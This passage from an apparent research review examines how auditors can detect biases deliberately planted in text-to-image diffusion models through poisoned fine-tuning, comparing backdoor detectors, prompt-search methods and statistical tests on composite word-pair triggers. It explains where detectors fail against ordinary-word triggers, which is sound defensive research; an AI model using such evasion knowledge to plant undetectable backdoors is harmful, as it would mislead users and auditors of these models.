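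Applying both thresholds to the six B² associations gives a similar result. If the expected rate comes from the clean model, five of the six exceed it by more than 0.3 over varied prompts, but only the dark-skinned doctor exceeds it by more than 0.6. In the repair benchmark, the VLMs found the librarian's red glasses in 42 to 47% of the poisoned model's images, so this association could not reach a severity of 0.5.

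The large drop in F1 in the threshold study is puzzling. If people selected the test images because they contained the planted attribute, its rate should be close to 100% and its severity close to one minus the expected rate. A cowboy hat on a surgeon should then easily pass a threshold of 0.6. Either the VLM overlooked the attribute in many images, the expected rates were surprisingly high, or the study used other images. The supplement lists red glasses among the attributes missed at higher thresholds, but they weren't in the five-association detection test, which suggests the last explanation.

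### What AutoDebias does well

AutoDebias still improves considerably on OpenBias for planted associations. Detection needs only a prompt and ten images, so an outsider could try it on a paid service. The B² figures suggest that AutoDebias would often be right if the auditor already suspects a prompt and has a clean model to supply the expected rate.

Cai and colleagues can also reply that their main aim is to remove harmful associations, and a model's owner may not care where these came from. A generator that puts cowboy hats on female surgeons needs fixing whether the cause is an attacker or unusual training images. Their problem statement covers models that are "potentially backdoored or biased", and the repair stage works the same way on both. The preprint's abstract accordingly introduces AutoDebias as a remedy for unintended social biases such as gender and racial stereotypes. The CVPR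 abstract reports the same 91.6% accuracy but presents AutoDebias as a defence against malicious backdoors.

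## Can detectors built for other backdoors catch planted biases?

AutoDebias needs a suspect prompt to start from, and so do most backdoor detectors from security research. Those detectors usually protect a running service by checking each prompt a user submits for a trigger. An auditor could also run them on test prompts and see which ones they flag.

T2IShield, UFID and Dynamic Attention Analysis would probably miss most planted biases. This is an inference from their results on other backdoors, because their published tests include no planted biases. They do well on backdoors that take over the whole picture but much worse on some that change only one object, and a planted bias usually changes even less.

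### What the detectors measure

Most of these detectors examine the model's internals while it generates an image. Stable Diffusion splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each denoising step, it calculates how strongly each region of the picture should depend on each token. The weights for a single token form a grid called a cross-attention map. In an ordinary picture of a dog on a beach, the map for "dog" is strongest where the dog is, and the map for "beach" is strongest on the sand.

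Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *T2IShield*, observed that a trigger can make these maps look alike. Their explanation is that the trigger has to suppress the other tokens to force a particular picture. T2IShield's simpler test averages each token's map over 50 denoising steps and then computes

F = (1/L) Σ ‖Mᵢ − M̄‖

Here L is the number of tokens, Mᵢ is the map for token i and M̄ is the mean of all the maps. The bars give the size of the difference, calculated as the square root of the summed squared differences over the grid. A low F means the maps are alike, and T2IShield flags any prompt with F below 2.5. A second test applies a classifier to the maps' covariance, which measures how they vary together. Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on 3,000 triggered and 3,000 clean prompts.

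The same group then looked at how the maps change during denoising. Every prompt ends with an invisible marker whose numbers summarise the whole text. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, found that the end marker's map changes faster than the average map when the prompt is clean, and more slowly when it contains a trigger. The simpler version of Dynamic Attention Analysis (DAA) computes

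D = Σ (Δ_end − Δ_others)

where Δ_end is the size of the change in the end marker's map from one step to the next, and Δ_others is the average change for the other tokens. The sum covers a few early steps, and a low D counts as a sign of a trigger. A second version also models how the maps influence each other. DAA needs only the first five or six denoising steps, so it takes about 0.3 to 0.4 seconds per prompt. In the same comparison, T2IShield took 3.2 seconds and UFID 47.

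Zhai, Li and colleagues (2025) look for triggers by measuring neuron activations, the values that the network's units produce as they process an input. They observed that trigger tokens tend to change these activations significantly in the early stage of generation. Their detector, NaviT2I, therefore analyses how much the tokens in a prompt change the activations, and an unusually large change suggests a trigger. They first called the detector NaviDet, and renamed it in the version for the computer vision conference ICCV, *Efficient Input-Level Backdoor Defense on Text-to-Image Synthesis via Neuron Activation Variation* (2025).

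T2IShield, DAA and NaviT2I all require access to the model's internals. UFID needs only prompts and images, so an outsider could use it on a paid service. Guan, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *UFID*, assume that a trigger keeps producing its target even when the rest of the prompt changes. UFID adds random phrases to the prompt, such as "Iron Man" or "Kitchen Dish Washer", and generates an image from each version. By default it uses four such variations. It then converts the images to vectors with CLIP and calculates

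density = Σ similarity(m, n) / (k(k − 1))

where k is the number of images and the sum runs over every pair. A clean prompt should give varied pictures and a low density, while a triggered prompt should give similar pictures and a high one.

### Scores on known backdoors

T2IShield's first tests used Stable Diffusion 1.4 and two attacks, Rickrolling and Villan Diffusion. Rickrolling uses as its trigger a letter that looks like an ordinary one but comes from another alphabet or carries an accent. Villan Diffusion uses a word such as "mignneko" or "kitty". On triggers that Wang and colleagues hadn't used in training, the covariance test had an average F1 of 88.9% and the simpler test 86.5%.

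Guan and colleagues tested UFID on the same two attacks and on Personalization, which exploits a method for teaching a model a new word from a few pictures. They reported the AUC, the probability that a detector rates a random triggered prompt as more suspicious than a random clean one, which is 0.5 for guessing. UFID's AUC ranged from 0.81 for Personalization to 0.96 for Villan Diffusion. NaviT2I's AUC averaged 0.963 over eight attacks, according to a second-hand report on Paper Notes, a website that summarises research papers.

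The tests of DAA allow a direct comparison of three detectors on five attacks. Wang and colleagues trained six backdoors for each attack and kept two of them for testing. The table gives F1 first and AUC second, both in per cent, using T2IShield's simpler test and DAA's second version. (The attack called IBA is unrelated to Huang's Implicit Bias Injection.)

| Attack | Trigger | T2IShield | UFID | DAA |
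|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | Look-alike letter | 96.9 / 100.0 | 81.8 / 98.3 | 99.0 / 99.8 |
| Villan Diffusion | Word | 80.0 / 88.9 | 65.7 / 99.4 | 96.5 / 99.5 |
| EvilEdit | Short phrase | 7.8 / 57.1 | 19.7 / 53.1 | 74.8 / 80.2 |
| IBA | Sentence structure | 0.7 / 94.1 | 0.0 / 65.6 | 66.7 / 97.5 |
| BadT2I | Invisible character | 22.2 / 59.9 | 5.2 / 70.1 | 60.5 / 61.3 |
| Average | | 41.5 / 80.0 | 34.5 / 77.3 | 79.5 / 87.7 |

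DAA is clearly the best on average, but its lower F1 scores are less impressive than they look. Half of the prompts in the dataset contained a trigger, so a detector that flagged every prompt would have an F1 of 66.7%. On BadT2I, DAA's F1 is below that and its AUC is not far above chance. UFID has the best AUC on that attack.

T2IShield fails on IBA for a different reason, which is that its threshold of 2.5 is wrong for this attack. It catches almost no triggered prompts, even though its AUC of 94.1% means that it usually ranks them as more suspicious than clean ones. An auditor could correct the threshold with examples of the backdoor, but wouldn't have any when searching for an unknown planted bias.

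Wang and colleagues also removed triggered prompts on which the attack had failed, according to both CLIP and a second image-text model. This is reasonable for comparing detectors, but the planted attributes in the B² study appeared in only 47 to 81% of images across varied prompts. An auditor would therefore sometimes have to detect a trigger that had no visible effect.

Other research suggests that these methods don't transfer well. *PEPPER* (2025), which proposes rewriting prompts to disable triggers, reports that existing defences don't generalise across diverse backdoors. Detection rates were lower in 2026 studies that used sentence-level triggers or clean-label data (poisoned examples whose captions match their images).

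### False alarms on clean prompts

For an audit, the false-alarm rate matters as much as the detection rate. Wang and colleagues and Guan and colleagues report other measures, but precision and recall (the hit rate on triggered prompts) allow an estimate. If a test has equal numbers of clean and triggered prompts, then

false-alarm rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision

The table applies this formula to T2IShield and to UFID's best and worst cases. All values are percentages.

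| Detector | Attack | Precision | Recall | Estimated false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2IShield, simpler test | Rickrolling | 92.5 | 97.8 | 8 |
| T2IShield, simpler test | Villan Diffusion | 66.1 | 95.8 | 49 |
| T2IShield, covariance test | Rickrolling | 96.6 | 85.8 | 3 |
| T2IShield, covariance test | Villan Diffusion | 80.2 | 95.0 | 23 |
| UFID, celebrity faces | Villan Diffusion | 92 | 95 | 8 |
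| UFID, Pokémon pictures | Personalization | 73 | 77 | 28 |

An F1 score alone gives only an upper limit on the false-alarm rate. DAA's score on Rickrolling implies that it flagged at most about 2% of clean prompts, but its score on EvilEdit allows for a rate of up to 67%. An AUC, such as the one for NaviT2I, doesn't determine a false-alarm rate, because the rate depends on the threshold.

As with AutoDebias, searching through ordinary prompts would produce many false alarms. Even with a false-alarm rate of 3%, a detector run on the seven million Midjourney prompts would flag about 210,000 clean ones, along with the handful that contain both "president" and "writing". It could still be useful for checking a short list of suspicious prompts.

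UFID can also raise false alarms because a clean model can be as repetitive as FLUX.1-dev was with princesses. The clean model's images could then have a high density without any trigger, although UFID's added phrases would bring in some variety.

UFID's threshold may not suit general prompts either. Guan and colleagues generated images from 20 clean prompts, computed each image's average similarity to the others and took the highest average as the threshold. Their prompts all described Pokémon or celebrities, so the images resembled one another. With 20 unrelated subjects, the threshold would probably be much lower, and the similarity between images generated from variations on a single clean prompt might exceed it. When Wang and colleagues tested UFID, they set its threshold using 3,000 clean prompts from real users.

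### The kinds of target in the tests

BackdoorDM, a benchmark by Lin and colleagues, shows which effects researchers usually study. The table counts the attack variants for each type of target. The last column gives the preservation rate, which measures how much of the prompt's other content still appears in the picture when the trigger is present. The rate is based on GPT-4o's answers to questions about whether the picture contains that content.

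| Target | Attack variants | Example | Preservation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed image | 5 | The same cat picture every time | Not applicable |
| Replaced object | 5 | A cat instead of a dog | 5.5–85.3% |
| Patch | 2 | A small image in one corner | 25.7–89.7% |
| Changed style | 2 | A black-and-white photo | 65.9–90.7% |
| Added object | 2, newly adapted | A zebra next to the dog | Not reported |

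Of these five types, adding an object is the closest to a planted bias and the least studied. Lin and colleagues had to adapt existing attacks to produce examples of it. They show pictures of the examples but don't score them, and they tested defences only on the other four types. None of the examples concerns a person's age, gender or skin colour.

The preservation rates help explain the uneven detection scores. In BackdoorDM, the version of Rickrolling that replaces the whole prompt preserves only 5.5% of the other content, while EvilEdit preserves 85.3% and the version of BadT2I that replaces an object preserves 82.2%. In the DAA comparison, T2IShield's simpler test had an F1 of 96.9% on Rickrolling but only 7.8% on EvilEdit and 22.2% on BadT2I. The comparison is loose because the two studies used different triggers and targets, but it fits Wang and colleagues' explanation of T2IShield's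 signal. A trigger that doesn't suppress the other words is less likely to make their maps alike.

Lin and colleagues found more direct evidence in the maps themselves, which clearly became alike for an attack that produces a fixed image but remained distinguishable for EvilEdit. They suggest that replacing one specific object has little influence on the rest of the description.

At least for T2IShield, how unusual the trigger looks seems to matter less than the target. Its covariance test had an F1 of 93.3% for the ordinary word "kitty" and 87.3% for the invented "mignneko", both in Villan Diffusion. Two triggers are not much evidence, but they suggest that using a common word as the trigger isn't enough to hide a backdoor that replaces the whole picture.

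### Which signals should weaken

The same reasoning should apply to the writing president, although nobody appears to have run these four detectors on it. The prompt "a president writing a letter at a desk" still produces a president, a letter and a desk, so each word should keep its own region of the picture, and T2IShield's signal should be weak or absent.

T2IShield's later stages would also have difficulty with a composite trigger. After flagging a prompt, T2IShield cuts the text in half and generates an image from each half, assuming that the half with the trigger will reproduce the original image. It repeats this until it finds a single token. If the first cut separates "president" from "writing", neither half contains the full trigger, so T2IShield might find no match and dismiss a correct detection as a false alarm.

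T2IShield's repair would also be risky, because it neutralises a trigger by making the model treat it like an empty prompt. This does little harm when the trigger is an invented word, but a model that ignored the word "president" would be much less useful.

UFID's signal should be weak for a different reason. It compares whole images, and a clean model's images would also resemble each other, since most would show a president with a pen. The added phrases leave both trigger words in place, so the bald man with the red tie should still appear in many of the biased model's images, but this should add little to their overall similarity. The planted attribute made only a modest difference in Naseh and colleagues' clustering test, which also used whole images.

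Guan and colleagues acknowledge that UFID works poorly when a backdoor's outputs are as varied as clean ones. In their example, the poisoned model draws a bicycle instead of a motorbike, and the density scores for clean and triggered prompts are hard to tell apart. They added a second score for how poorly the image matches the prompt, which raised the AUC to 0.94 for replaced objects in a test with 100 prompts. This works because a bicycle doesn't match the word "motorbike". The second score should add very little against B², because a bald president still matches "president" and the CLIP alignment scores of the clean and poisoned B² models were almost identical.

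NaviT2I is harder to apply when the triggers are ordinary words, because ordinary words are supposed to affect the picture. An invisible character should have almost no effect, so a large change in the activations is suspicious. But "president" determines who is in the picture and "writing" determines what that person is doing, so both should cause large changes even in a clean model. A planted association might increase those changes, but to be detected, the increase would have to stand out from the normal variation between words.

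The timing of the signal may also vary, so an early signal in one type of backdoor doesn't guarantee one in another. NaviT2I relies on the early stage of generation, but in one backdoored Stable Diffusion model, Lin and colleagues found that the differences in activation between triggered and clean prompts became more distinct as generation progressed. These findings don't contradict each other, because Lin and colleagues compared the overall strength of individual neurons, while NaviT2I measures the effect of individual tokens.

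The evidence for DAA is less clear. Its AUC on EvilEdit is 80.2%, so the end marker can behave unusually even when most of the scene survives. On BadT2I, its AUC is only 61.3%. DAA's clean test prompts were the triggered prompts with the trigger removed. That comparison is fair when the trigger is an invisible character, but removing "writing" from a prompt changes the scene, which would change attention even in a clean model.

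### Which signals might survive

Signals that measure one word's effect on another seem the most promising. *Fine-Grained Prompt Screening* (Xu et al., 2025) examines how each word affects the object words in the cross-attention layers, instead of its effect on the whole image. In tests on four attacks, it reports that the method can detect a triggered prompt and locate the trigger at the same time. In the example of the writing president, the method could look for an unusual effect of "writing" on "president". It may still fail, because an attention map shows where in the image a word acts, but not necessarily whether the man there has hair.

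Lin and colleagues suggest that a detector could also use the maps to check for mismatches between a word and the region its map covers. In their EvilEdit example, the map for "dog" covers a cat. This check would be less useful for a planted bias, because the map for "president" would still cover a president. A planted red tie or top hat might lie in a region that no word in the prompt explains, but the same is true of many details that clean models add.

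An auditor with a clean reference model could compare its internal signals with the suspect model's on the same prompt. If "writing" changes the activations for the president much more in the suspect model than in the clean one, the word's ordinary effect can't account for the difference. This comparison would remove much of the natural variation that makes common words hard to judge. But ordinary fine-tuning also changes a model's internals, so the auditor would need harmless fine-tuned models as controls.

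UFID's method of varying the prompt could also be useful if, instead of computing the similarity of whole images, the auditor used a VLM to find attributes that recur across the variations, much as AutoDebias does for a single prompt. A red tie that appears with "Iron Man", "Kitchen Dish Washer" and several other unrelated phrases added to the prompt is less likely to come from the details of one scene. It could still be a natural bias, and the auditor would still have to start with a prompt that contains both trigger words.

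## How can an auditor find a trigger that nobody has named?

An auditor with no suspicious prompt could try every pairing of a common noun with a verb. With 2,000 nouns and 1,000 verbs there are 2 million pairs, and ten images for each make 20 million images. Naseh and colleagues thought this infeasible. *Scaling Exposes the Trigger* (2026) also describes the large number of possible triggers as an obstacle for defences that examine a whole model instead of single prompts.

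For pairs of common words, "infeasible" may be too strong. The timings in *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* imply that an H100, a data-centre graphics chip, takes about 0.7 seconds to generate an image with Stable Diffusion 1.5. Twenty million images would take about five and a half months on one chip, or less than two days on a hundred. A large company could pay for that, although a VLM would still have to examine every picture. But three-word triggers would require a thousand times as many images if 1,000 adjectives were added to the list, which gives 2 billion combinations and 20 billion images.

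### Chance hits among two million pairs

Even with unlimited images, the auditor would have to deal with false alarms. Suppose an attribute normally appears in 12% of images, as the bald man with the red tie does when the clean Stable Diffusion XL draws presidents writing. If the auditor generates 20 images for each pair and flags any pair where ten or more show the attribute, chance alone will flag about 3.6 pairs in 100,000. Over 2 million pairs, that produces about 70 false alarms, and at most a few of the flagged pairs are real. Checking more than one attribute produces even more false alarms.

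Testing in two stages solves most of this problem. In the first stage, the auditor generates ten images per pair and keeps the pairs with at least five hits. If the natural rate is 12% everywhere, about 7,400 harmless pairs get through. A planted association with a rate of 64.6%, like the bald president's, gets through 90% of the time. In the second stage, the auditor generates 50 new images for each remaining pair and requires at least 20 hits, which the planted association almost always gets. This stage adds only about 370,000 images and cuts the expected number of false alarms to well below one.

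The second stage needs new images, because some pairs passed the first stage by chance. The images should also come from differently worded prompts, because one odd prompt can give the same odd result every time.

Two-stage testing removes only the associations that appear by chance in the sample. Strong natural biases will still pass both stages, and the auditor has to distinguish them from planted associations by other means.

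### Breeding prompts that lack variety

Two methods from December 2025 try far fewer prompts because they use earlier results to choose the next ones. MineTheGap, by Cohen and colleagues, is a genetic algorithm, which keeps the best candidates from each round and makes variants of them. The language model Llama 3.1 8B first writes 15 prompts of up to eight words. The image generator draws 15 images for each prompt, and MineTheGap scores how biased each set is. The five prompts with the most biased images go on to the next round, where the language model writes two variants of each, such as "a nurse" or "a dentist" for "a doctor". It also adds five unrelated prompts so that the search doesn't get stuck on one subject.

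To score a prompt, the language model writes 15 descriptions that fill in what the prompt left open, such as "a photo of a female doctor" or "a photo of a doctor in a busy emergency room". CLIP then measures the similarity S(i, j) between each description i and each image j. The score is

score = ½ [Q(max over j of S(i, j)) + Q(max over i of S(i, j))] / mean of all S(i, j)

The first maximum finds the closest image for each description, and the second finds the closest description for each image. Q takes the fourth smallest of the 15 values. If the generator draws only male doctors in quiet offices, several descriptions have no good match and the score falls, so a lower score means more bias. Nobody has to name an attribute in advance, and the unmatched descriptions indicate what is missing.

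Cohen and colleagues ran the search 50 times on each of four models: Stable Diffusion 1.4, 2.1 and 3, and FLUX.1 Schnell. In a separate comparison over 25 rounds, the search found more strongly biased prompts than a language model that wrote 15 new prompts each round. Many of the biases it found concern the picture's setting. For example, FLUX.1 Schnell kept placing a playing dog on a field of grass.

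In a user study with 40 questions, participants compared images from a mined prompt with images from a random one. Most participants judged the random prompt's images more biased in only four questions. The differences in score correlated with the votes at 0.71. This correlation may slightly overstate how well the score matches human judgment, because the percentile used in the formula is also the one that best fits these votes.

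Cohen and colleagues then tested each model's mined prompts on the other three models. Every model was most biased on its own prompts, but also showed fairly strong bias on prompts mined from the others. An auditor who mines a suspect model should therefore expect a list full of associations that many generators share, such as dogs on grass. A planted association could rank below them.

A planted association might not rank high, since the score is higher when images vary less. A top hat in half of Einstein's pictures adds variety, so it could make the model look less biased, as it could with OpenBias's severity score. CLIP may also overlook a small detail such as a tie.

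A different score could help with both problems. Cohen and colleagues designed the loop to work with any score, and in a simple demonstration it found prompts that produced mostly red, green or blue images within about four rounds. An auditor with a reference model could score prompts by how much the suspect model's images differ from the reference model's, so that tendencies the two models share would largely cancel out.

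### Steering a prompt towards one attribute

The second method, Bias-Guided Prompt Search, builds a prompt one token at a time. Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues developed it to find neutral-sounding prompts that produce mostly men, for instance, or mostly women. For a prompt s and a target value a of the attribute A, it maximises

J(s) = log P(s) + λ log [(1/K) Σ P(A = a | noise k, s)]

P(s) is the probability that a language model assigns to the prompt, and including it keeps the prompt readable. The sum averages a classifier's estimates over K different noise starts, and λ sets the weight of the attribute relative to readability. The classifier reads the activations in the middle of the denoising network about halfway through generation, so it doesn't need finished pictures.

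At each step, the method starts with ten unfinished prompts and considers about ten continuations of each. It scores these roughly 100 candidates with the formula and keeps the best ten, repeating until the prompts end or reach 20 tokens. The language model, Mistral 7B, is instructed not to mention the attribute. With K = 10, producing one finished prompt requires 20,000 passes through the denoising network, which take 2.4 minutes on an H100.

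Plitsis and colleagues wrote 100 prompts per method, removed those that revealed the attribute, and generated ten images from each of the rest. The table gives the percentage of images with the target attribute. "Told to bias" means the language model was instructed to favour the target subtly but got no feedback from the image generator. The search results are for λ = 100.

| Image model | Target | Language model alone | Told to bias | Search |
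|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Men | 69 | 85 | 91 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Women | 27 | 46 | 66 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Black people | 6 | 5 | 27 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5, fine-tuned to reduce bias | Men | 59 | 73 | 76 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | Women | 25 | 50 | 80 |
| Flux | Men | 55 | 81 | 61 |

The search helps most where stereotypes are a poor guide, as with women and Black people in Stable Diffusion 1.5. On Flux it did worse than plain instructions. Plitsis and colleagues used only one noise start there to save computing time, which may have limited the search. Stronger steering can also produce prompts that reveal the gender. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, about a sixth of the gender prompts did so and had to be discarded.

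Some of the associations found depend on combinations of words. Adding "with intense focus" to a prompt about a scientist raised the share of men from 65% to 95%. A composite trigger has a similar effect, but nobody is known to have poisoned this model.

The main drawback for finding planted associations is that the auditor must name the attribute and have a classifier for it. Classifiers for gender and race are easy to get, but one for red ties would need training on labelled examples. An auditor might prepare a few dozen classifiers for likely targets, such as brand logos or party colours, but would still miss any attribute not on the list.

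### Getting from one word to two

Neither Cohen and colleagues nor Plitsis and colleagues report a test on a poisoned model. The closest case is the debiased models, whose behaviour was deliberately changed, but that search looked for prompts on which the change had not worked. An auditor can therefore only infer whether either method could find a composite trigger.

An auditor is unlikely to find a trigger by chance. Fifty MineTheGap runs of 25 rounds would try 18,750 prompts. If each prompt contained one noun and one verb, picked at random from the 2 million pairs, the chance of including a particular pair would be just under 1%. A language model doesn't pick at random, and it may well generate a prompt about a president writing sooner than most pairs, but it is unlikely to generate one that combines a professor and "cinematic".

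A guided search improves its prompts in small steps, so it needs some sign of progress before a prompt contains both trigger words. The single-word leak in the B² models could provide that sign.

For "president" alone, an auditor needs about 180 images from each model to tell the poisoned model's rate of 18.6% from the clean one's 8.5%. This assumes a 5% significance level, an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and independent images, ideally one from each of 180 prompts. The next table repeats this calculation for the word with the larger leak in each B² pair, using the rates Naseh and colleagues measured.

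| Word tested alone | Planted attribute | Gap between models (percentage points) | Images needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| professor | woman | 45.0 | 17 |
| reading | dark skin | 21.3 | 56 |
| president | bald, red tie | 10.1 | 180 |
| Chinese | old person | 10.5 | 330 |
| Einstein | top hat | 5.6 | 470 |
| writing | yellow wall | 2.5 | 4,300 |

Where the leak is large enough, the search needs far fewer images. Suppose the auditor tests 2,000 nouns one at a time for one attribute, with 180 images per noun from each of the two models. That takes 720,000 images, and about 50 harmless nouns will look suspicious by chance. Pairing those 50 with 1,000 verbs, at ten images per pair, takes another 500,000. The total is about 1.2 million images, compared with 20 million for testing every noun-verb pair. A noun like "president" has an 80% chance of making the shortlist.

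The two published methods use too few images to detect most of these leaks. MineTheGap draws 15 per prompt and the token-by-token search averages ten noise starts, which would reveal the professor's gender but probably not the president's tie. The token-by-token search could still find the trigger if "president" is already in an unfinished prompt and "writing" comes up as a possible next word. The rate would then jump to about 65%, which ten noise starts would usually show. However, it is difficult to keep "president" among the ten surviving prompts until then.

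The leak may not always be present, and Naseh and colleagues describe the leak as a limitation of their attack. If a model responded only to the complete pair, prompts with only one of the words would produce normal images, and a search guided by images would be no better than trying pairs at random. Later fine-tuning by other owners could also shrink the leak below what an auditor can practically measure.

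A biased prompt doesn't show which words form the trigger, which may be any of the 28 pairs in an eight-word prompt. The auditor can remove one word at a time and generate new images. If the trigger is a composite of two words, the attribute should appear less often when either one is removed. GradBias, which scores words individually, could help the auditor choose which words to remove first.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

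An auditor who has the model's weights may not need images for the first stage. *TokenScanner* (Liu and Zhang, 2026) describes a method that checks every token in the text encoder's vocabulary for signs that a LoRA adapter has learned to respond to it. A LoRA adds a change, ΔW, to the base model's weights. Each time a trigger appears in a training caption, training pushes ΔW slightly further in the direction of the numbers that represent the trigger. After many repetitions, ΔW should respond more strongly to the trigger than to unrelated words.

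TokenScanner places each token w in four short templates, such as "a photo of" followed by the token, and computes

score(w) = median of ‖ΔW_K h(w)‖ × ‖ΔW_V h(w)‖

Here h(w) is the text encoder's output for the token, and ΔW_K and ΔW_V are the changes to the two matrices through which a cross-attention layer reads the prompt. The median is over the layers and templates. The method then divides the sum of the five highest scores by the sum of the 20 highest. This ratio is 0.25 if all 20 are equal and rises if a few tokens score much higher than the rest. If the adapter also changes the text encoder, TokenScanner also measures how far each token's representation has moved. It flags an adapter that ranks above about 90% of known harmless ones. A scan takes 0.4 to 3.4 seconds once the model has loaded.

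Liu and Zhang tested 840 backdoored and 840 harmless adapters for Stable Diffusion 1.5. TokenScanner detected 96.6% of the backdoored ones and put a trigger token among its top five candidates in 99.4% of cases. It detected 95.8% of the adapters from one attack that used common keywords as triggers. NaviT2I detected 1.7% of those adapters, even though it was given prompts that contained the trigger.

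At the threshold Liu and Zhang set, the false-alarm rate was 11%, so about 770 of 7,000 harmless adapters on a sharing platform would need a closer look. A stricter threshold halved the false alarms but lowered the detection rate to 84.3%.

The tests included no B² word pairs, and TokenScanner scores tokens one at a time. It might still detect such pairs, because it measures how strongly the weights respond to a word, not how the word changes the picture. "President" and "writing" would both appear often in the poisoned captions, so both could score highly even if neither had a visible effect alone. The signal weakens as the trigger's share of the training captions falls, so it would be least reliable when a large dataset contains only a few poisoned samples. An adapter trained in good faith on pictures of presidents should also respond strongly to "president".

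The B² models are also fully fine-tuned, not adapters. For such models, Liu and Zhang obtain the weight change ΔW by subtracting the base model's weights from the suspect's, but they tested this only for checking individual prompts, half of which contained a trigger. If the vocabulary scan worked equally well on fully fine-tuned models, an auditor could take the 50 highest-scoring tokens and test all 1,225 pairs at ten images each. This would take 12,250 images and could find the trigger only if both of its words were among the 50.

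## How can an auditor tell whether a strong association was planted?

Suppose a search finds that the suspect model draws a bald man in a red tie for most prompts containing both "president" and "writing". The model may have inherited this association from its base model, someone may have fine-tuned it on an unbalanced set of pictures without noticing, or someone may have planted the association deliberately.

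Four tests can help an auditor judge whether an association was planted or is a natural bias. The auditor can compare the suspect model with a reference model, measure any effect the two words have together that neither has alone, look for the association in the training data, and check whether other models share it. None of these tests measures intent, and each can fail in a different way.

### Subtracting the clean model's rate

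The auditor gives the same prompts to the suspect model and to a reference model, and subtracts the reference model's attribute rate from the suspect's. A large difference means something changed the association after the reference version. The difference was large for all six B² associations. With both words in the prompt, the poisoned models' rates were about 25 to 63 percentage points above the clean models'.

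The test requires an earlier version that the auditor trusts. For a fine-tuned upload, that is usually the base model, downloaded from its original publisher, not the uploader. A paid service or a model trained from scratch may have no such version. If the base model's training data contained the poisoned images, both models would share the association and the difference would be close to zero.

People fine-tune a model to change what it draws, so ordinary fine-tuning also produces differences from the base model. A large difference is therefore good evidence that the association wasn't inherited, but it doesn't show whether the association was planted or accidental.

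### What the two words do together

The interaction contrast measures how much of an attribute rate depends on the combination of words:

contrast = rate with both words − rate with the first alone − rate with the second alone + rate with neither

If each word added a fixed number of percentage points, the contrast would be zero. For the bald president with the red tie, the poisoned model's contrast is 64.6 − 18.6 − 1.0 + 0.0 = 45.0 points. The clean model's contrast is 12.0 − 8.5 − 0.3 + 0.0 = 3.2 points.

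Naseh and colleagues published the rates but not the contrasts. The contrasts in the table come from simple arithmetic on the rates in their revised preprint. All values are in percentage points.

| Words | Attribute | Rise over clean model | Contrast, poisoned | Contrast, clean | Difference between contrasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| president + writing | bald, red tie | 52.6 | 45.0 | 3.2 | 41.8 |
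| doctor + reading | dark skin | 62.6 | 23.5 | −0.9 | 24.4 |
| Einstein + writing | top hat | 40.5 | 32.1 | −2.8 | 34.9 |
| Chinese + eating | old person | 24.9 | 10.5 | 0.9 | 9.6 |
| professor + cinematic | woman | 59.9 | −22.1 | −15.5 | −6.6 |
| president + writing | yellow wall | 36.7 | 13.7 | −19.5 | 33.2 |

The contrast works well for the president, the doctor and Einstein but misses the female professor, so a low contrast doesn't show that a model is clean. When the prompt has both "professor" and "cinematic", the poisoned model draws women about eight times as often as the clean one, yet its contrast is negative. This happens because the association leaks to prompts with only one of the words. The rates for "professor" alone and "cinematic" alone add up to 97.6%, so the contrast would have been only 9.4 even if every image with both words had shown a woman.

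The contrast also depends on the choice of neutral prompts. The B² prompts with neither word seem to cover many subjects, often without people, so few of the images show a woman. If those prompts had all produced people, half of them women, the clean model's contrast for the professor would have been +28 instead of −15.5. An auditor can avoid this problem with four matched prompts, such as "a person at a desk", "a president at a desk", "a person writing at a desk" and "a president writing at a desk".

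An auditor who has a reference model can also subtract its contrast from the audited model's, which largely cancels out the effect of badly chosen neutral prompts. This changes the conclusion about the yellow wall, whose contrast of 13.7 looks unremarkable alone but is 33.2 higher than the clean model's −19.5.

The contrast also assumes that the effects of words add up, but they could instead multiply the odds, meaning the share of images with the attribute divided by the share without it. In the poisoned doctor model, "doctor" alone multiplies the odds of a dark-skinned person by about 6.1, and "reading" alone by about 5.4. If the two effects multiplied, the rate with both words would be about 74%, not far below the 80.8% that Naseh and colleagues measured, so most of the interaction disappears on this scale. More of the interaction remains for Einstein's top hat, with an expected rate of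 18% and a measured rate of 47.4%. An auditor should put more trust in an interaction that appears on both scales.

Each of the four rates also has a sampling error, which adds to the uncertainty in the contrast. With 100 independent images per condition, the margin of error around the president's 45-point contrast is about 12 points. For the old Chinese person, it is about 17 points, which is larger than the contrast. To detect that contrast reliably (80% of the time, at a 5% significance level), the auditor would need about 560 images per condition.

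### Word pairs that interact in clean models

Words surely interact in clean models too, so a large contrast is not close to proof that an association was planted. A clean model probably draws most brides in white and most Indian people in everyday clothes, yet draws an Indian bride in red. "Indian" and "bride" would then have a large contrast for red dresses because of a wedding custom.

In *How Bias Binds*, Li and colleagues studied gender in images from an unpoisoned Stable Diffusion 1.5. They took 36 professions with known gender biases and added accessories suggested by GPT-3.5, with phrases such as "wearing a scarf" or "carrying a briefcase", as well as hats in seven colours. For each profession they generated 200 images and computed the fairness discrepancy, a score that is 0 when men and women are equally common and rises as one gender dominates.

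A scarf raised the score for assistants from below 0.6 to over 0.9, whereas a briefcase reduced the skew for secretaries. Blue hats increased the skew for physicians, which Li and colleagues link to surgical caps. Green hats increased it for assistants and several other office jobs but reduced it for farmers and guards. People don't particularly associate office workers with green hats, so a natural joint effect can look as arbitrary as a planted one.

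The effects also went in both directions. Averaged over the added phrases, the score fell from 0.96 to 0.69 for mechanics and from 0.97 to 0.63 for nurses, but rose from 0.59 to 0.68 for secretaries. The average over all professions stayed at 0.69. An auditor who looked only at this average would conclude that context has no effect.

However, these results don't quite establish the interaction that the contrast measures. The fairness discrepancy is the same whichever gender dominates. If green hats made women more likely in every picture, female-dominated jobs would become more skewed and male-dominated ones less, even without an interaction. Li and colleagues also don't report results for "a person wearing a green hat", so nobody can calculate the contrast from their figures.

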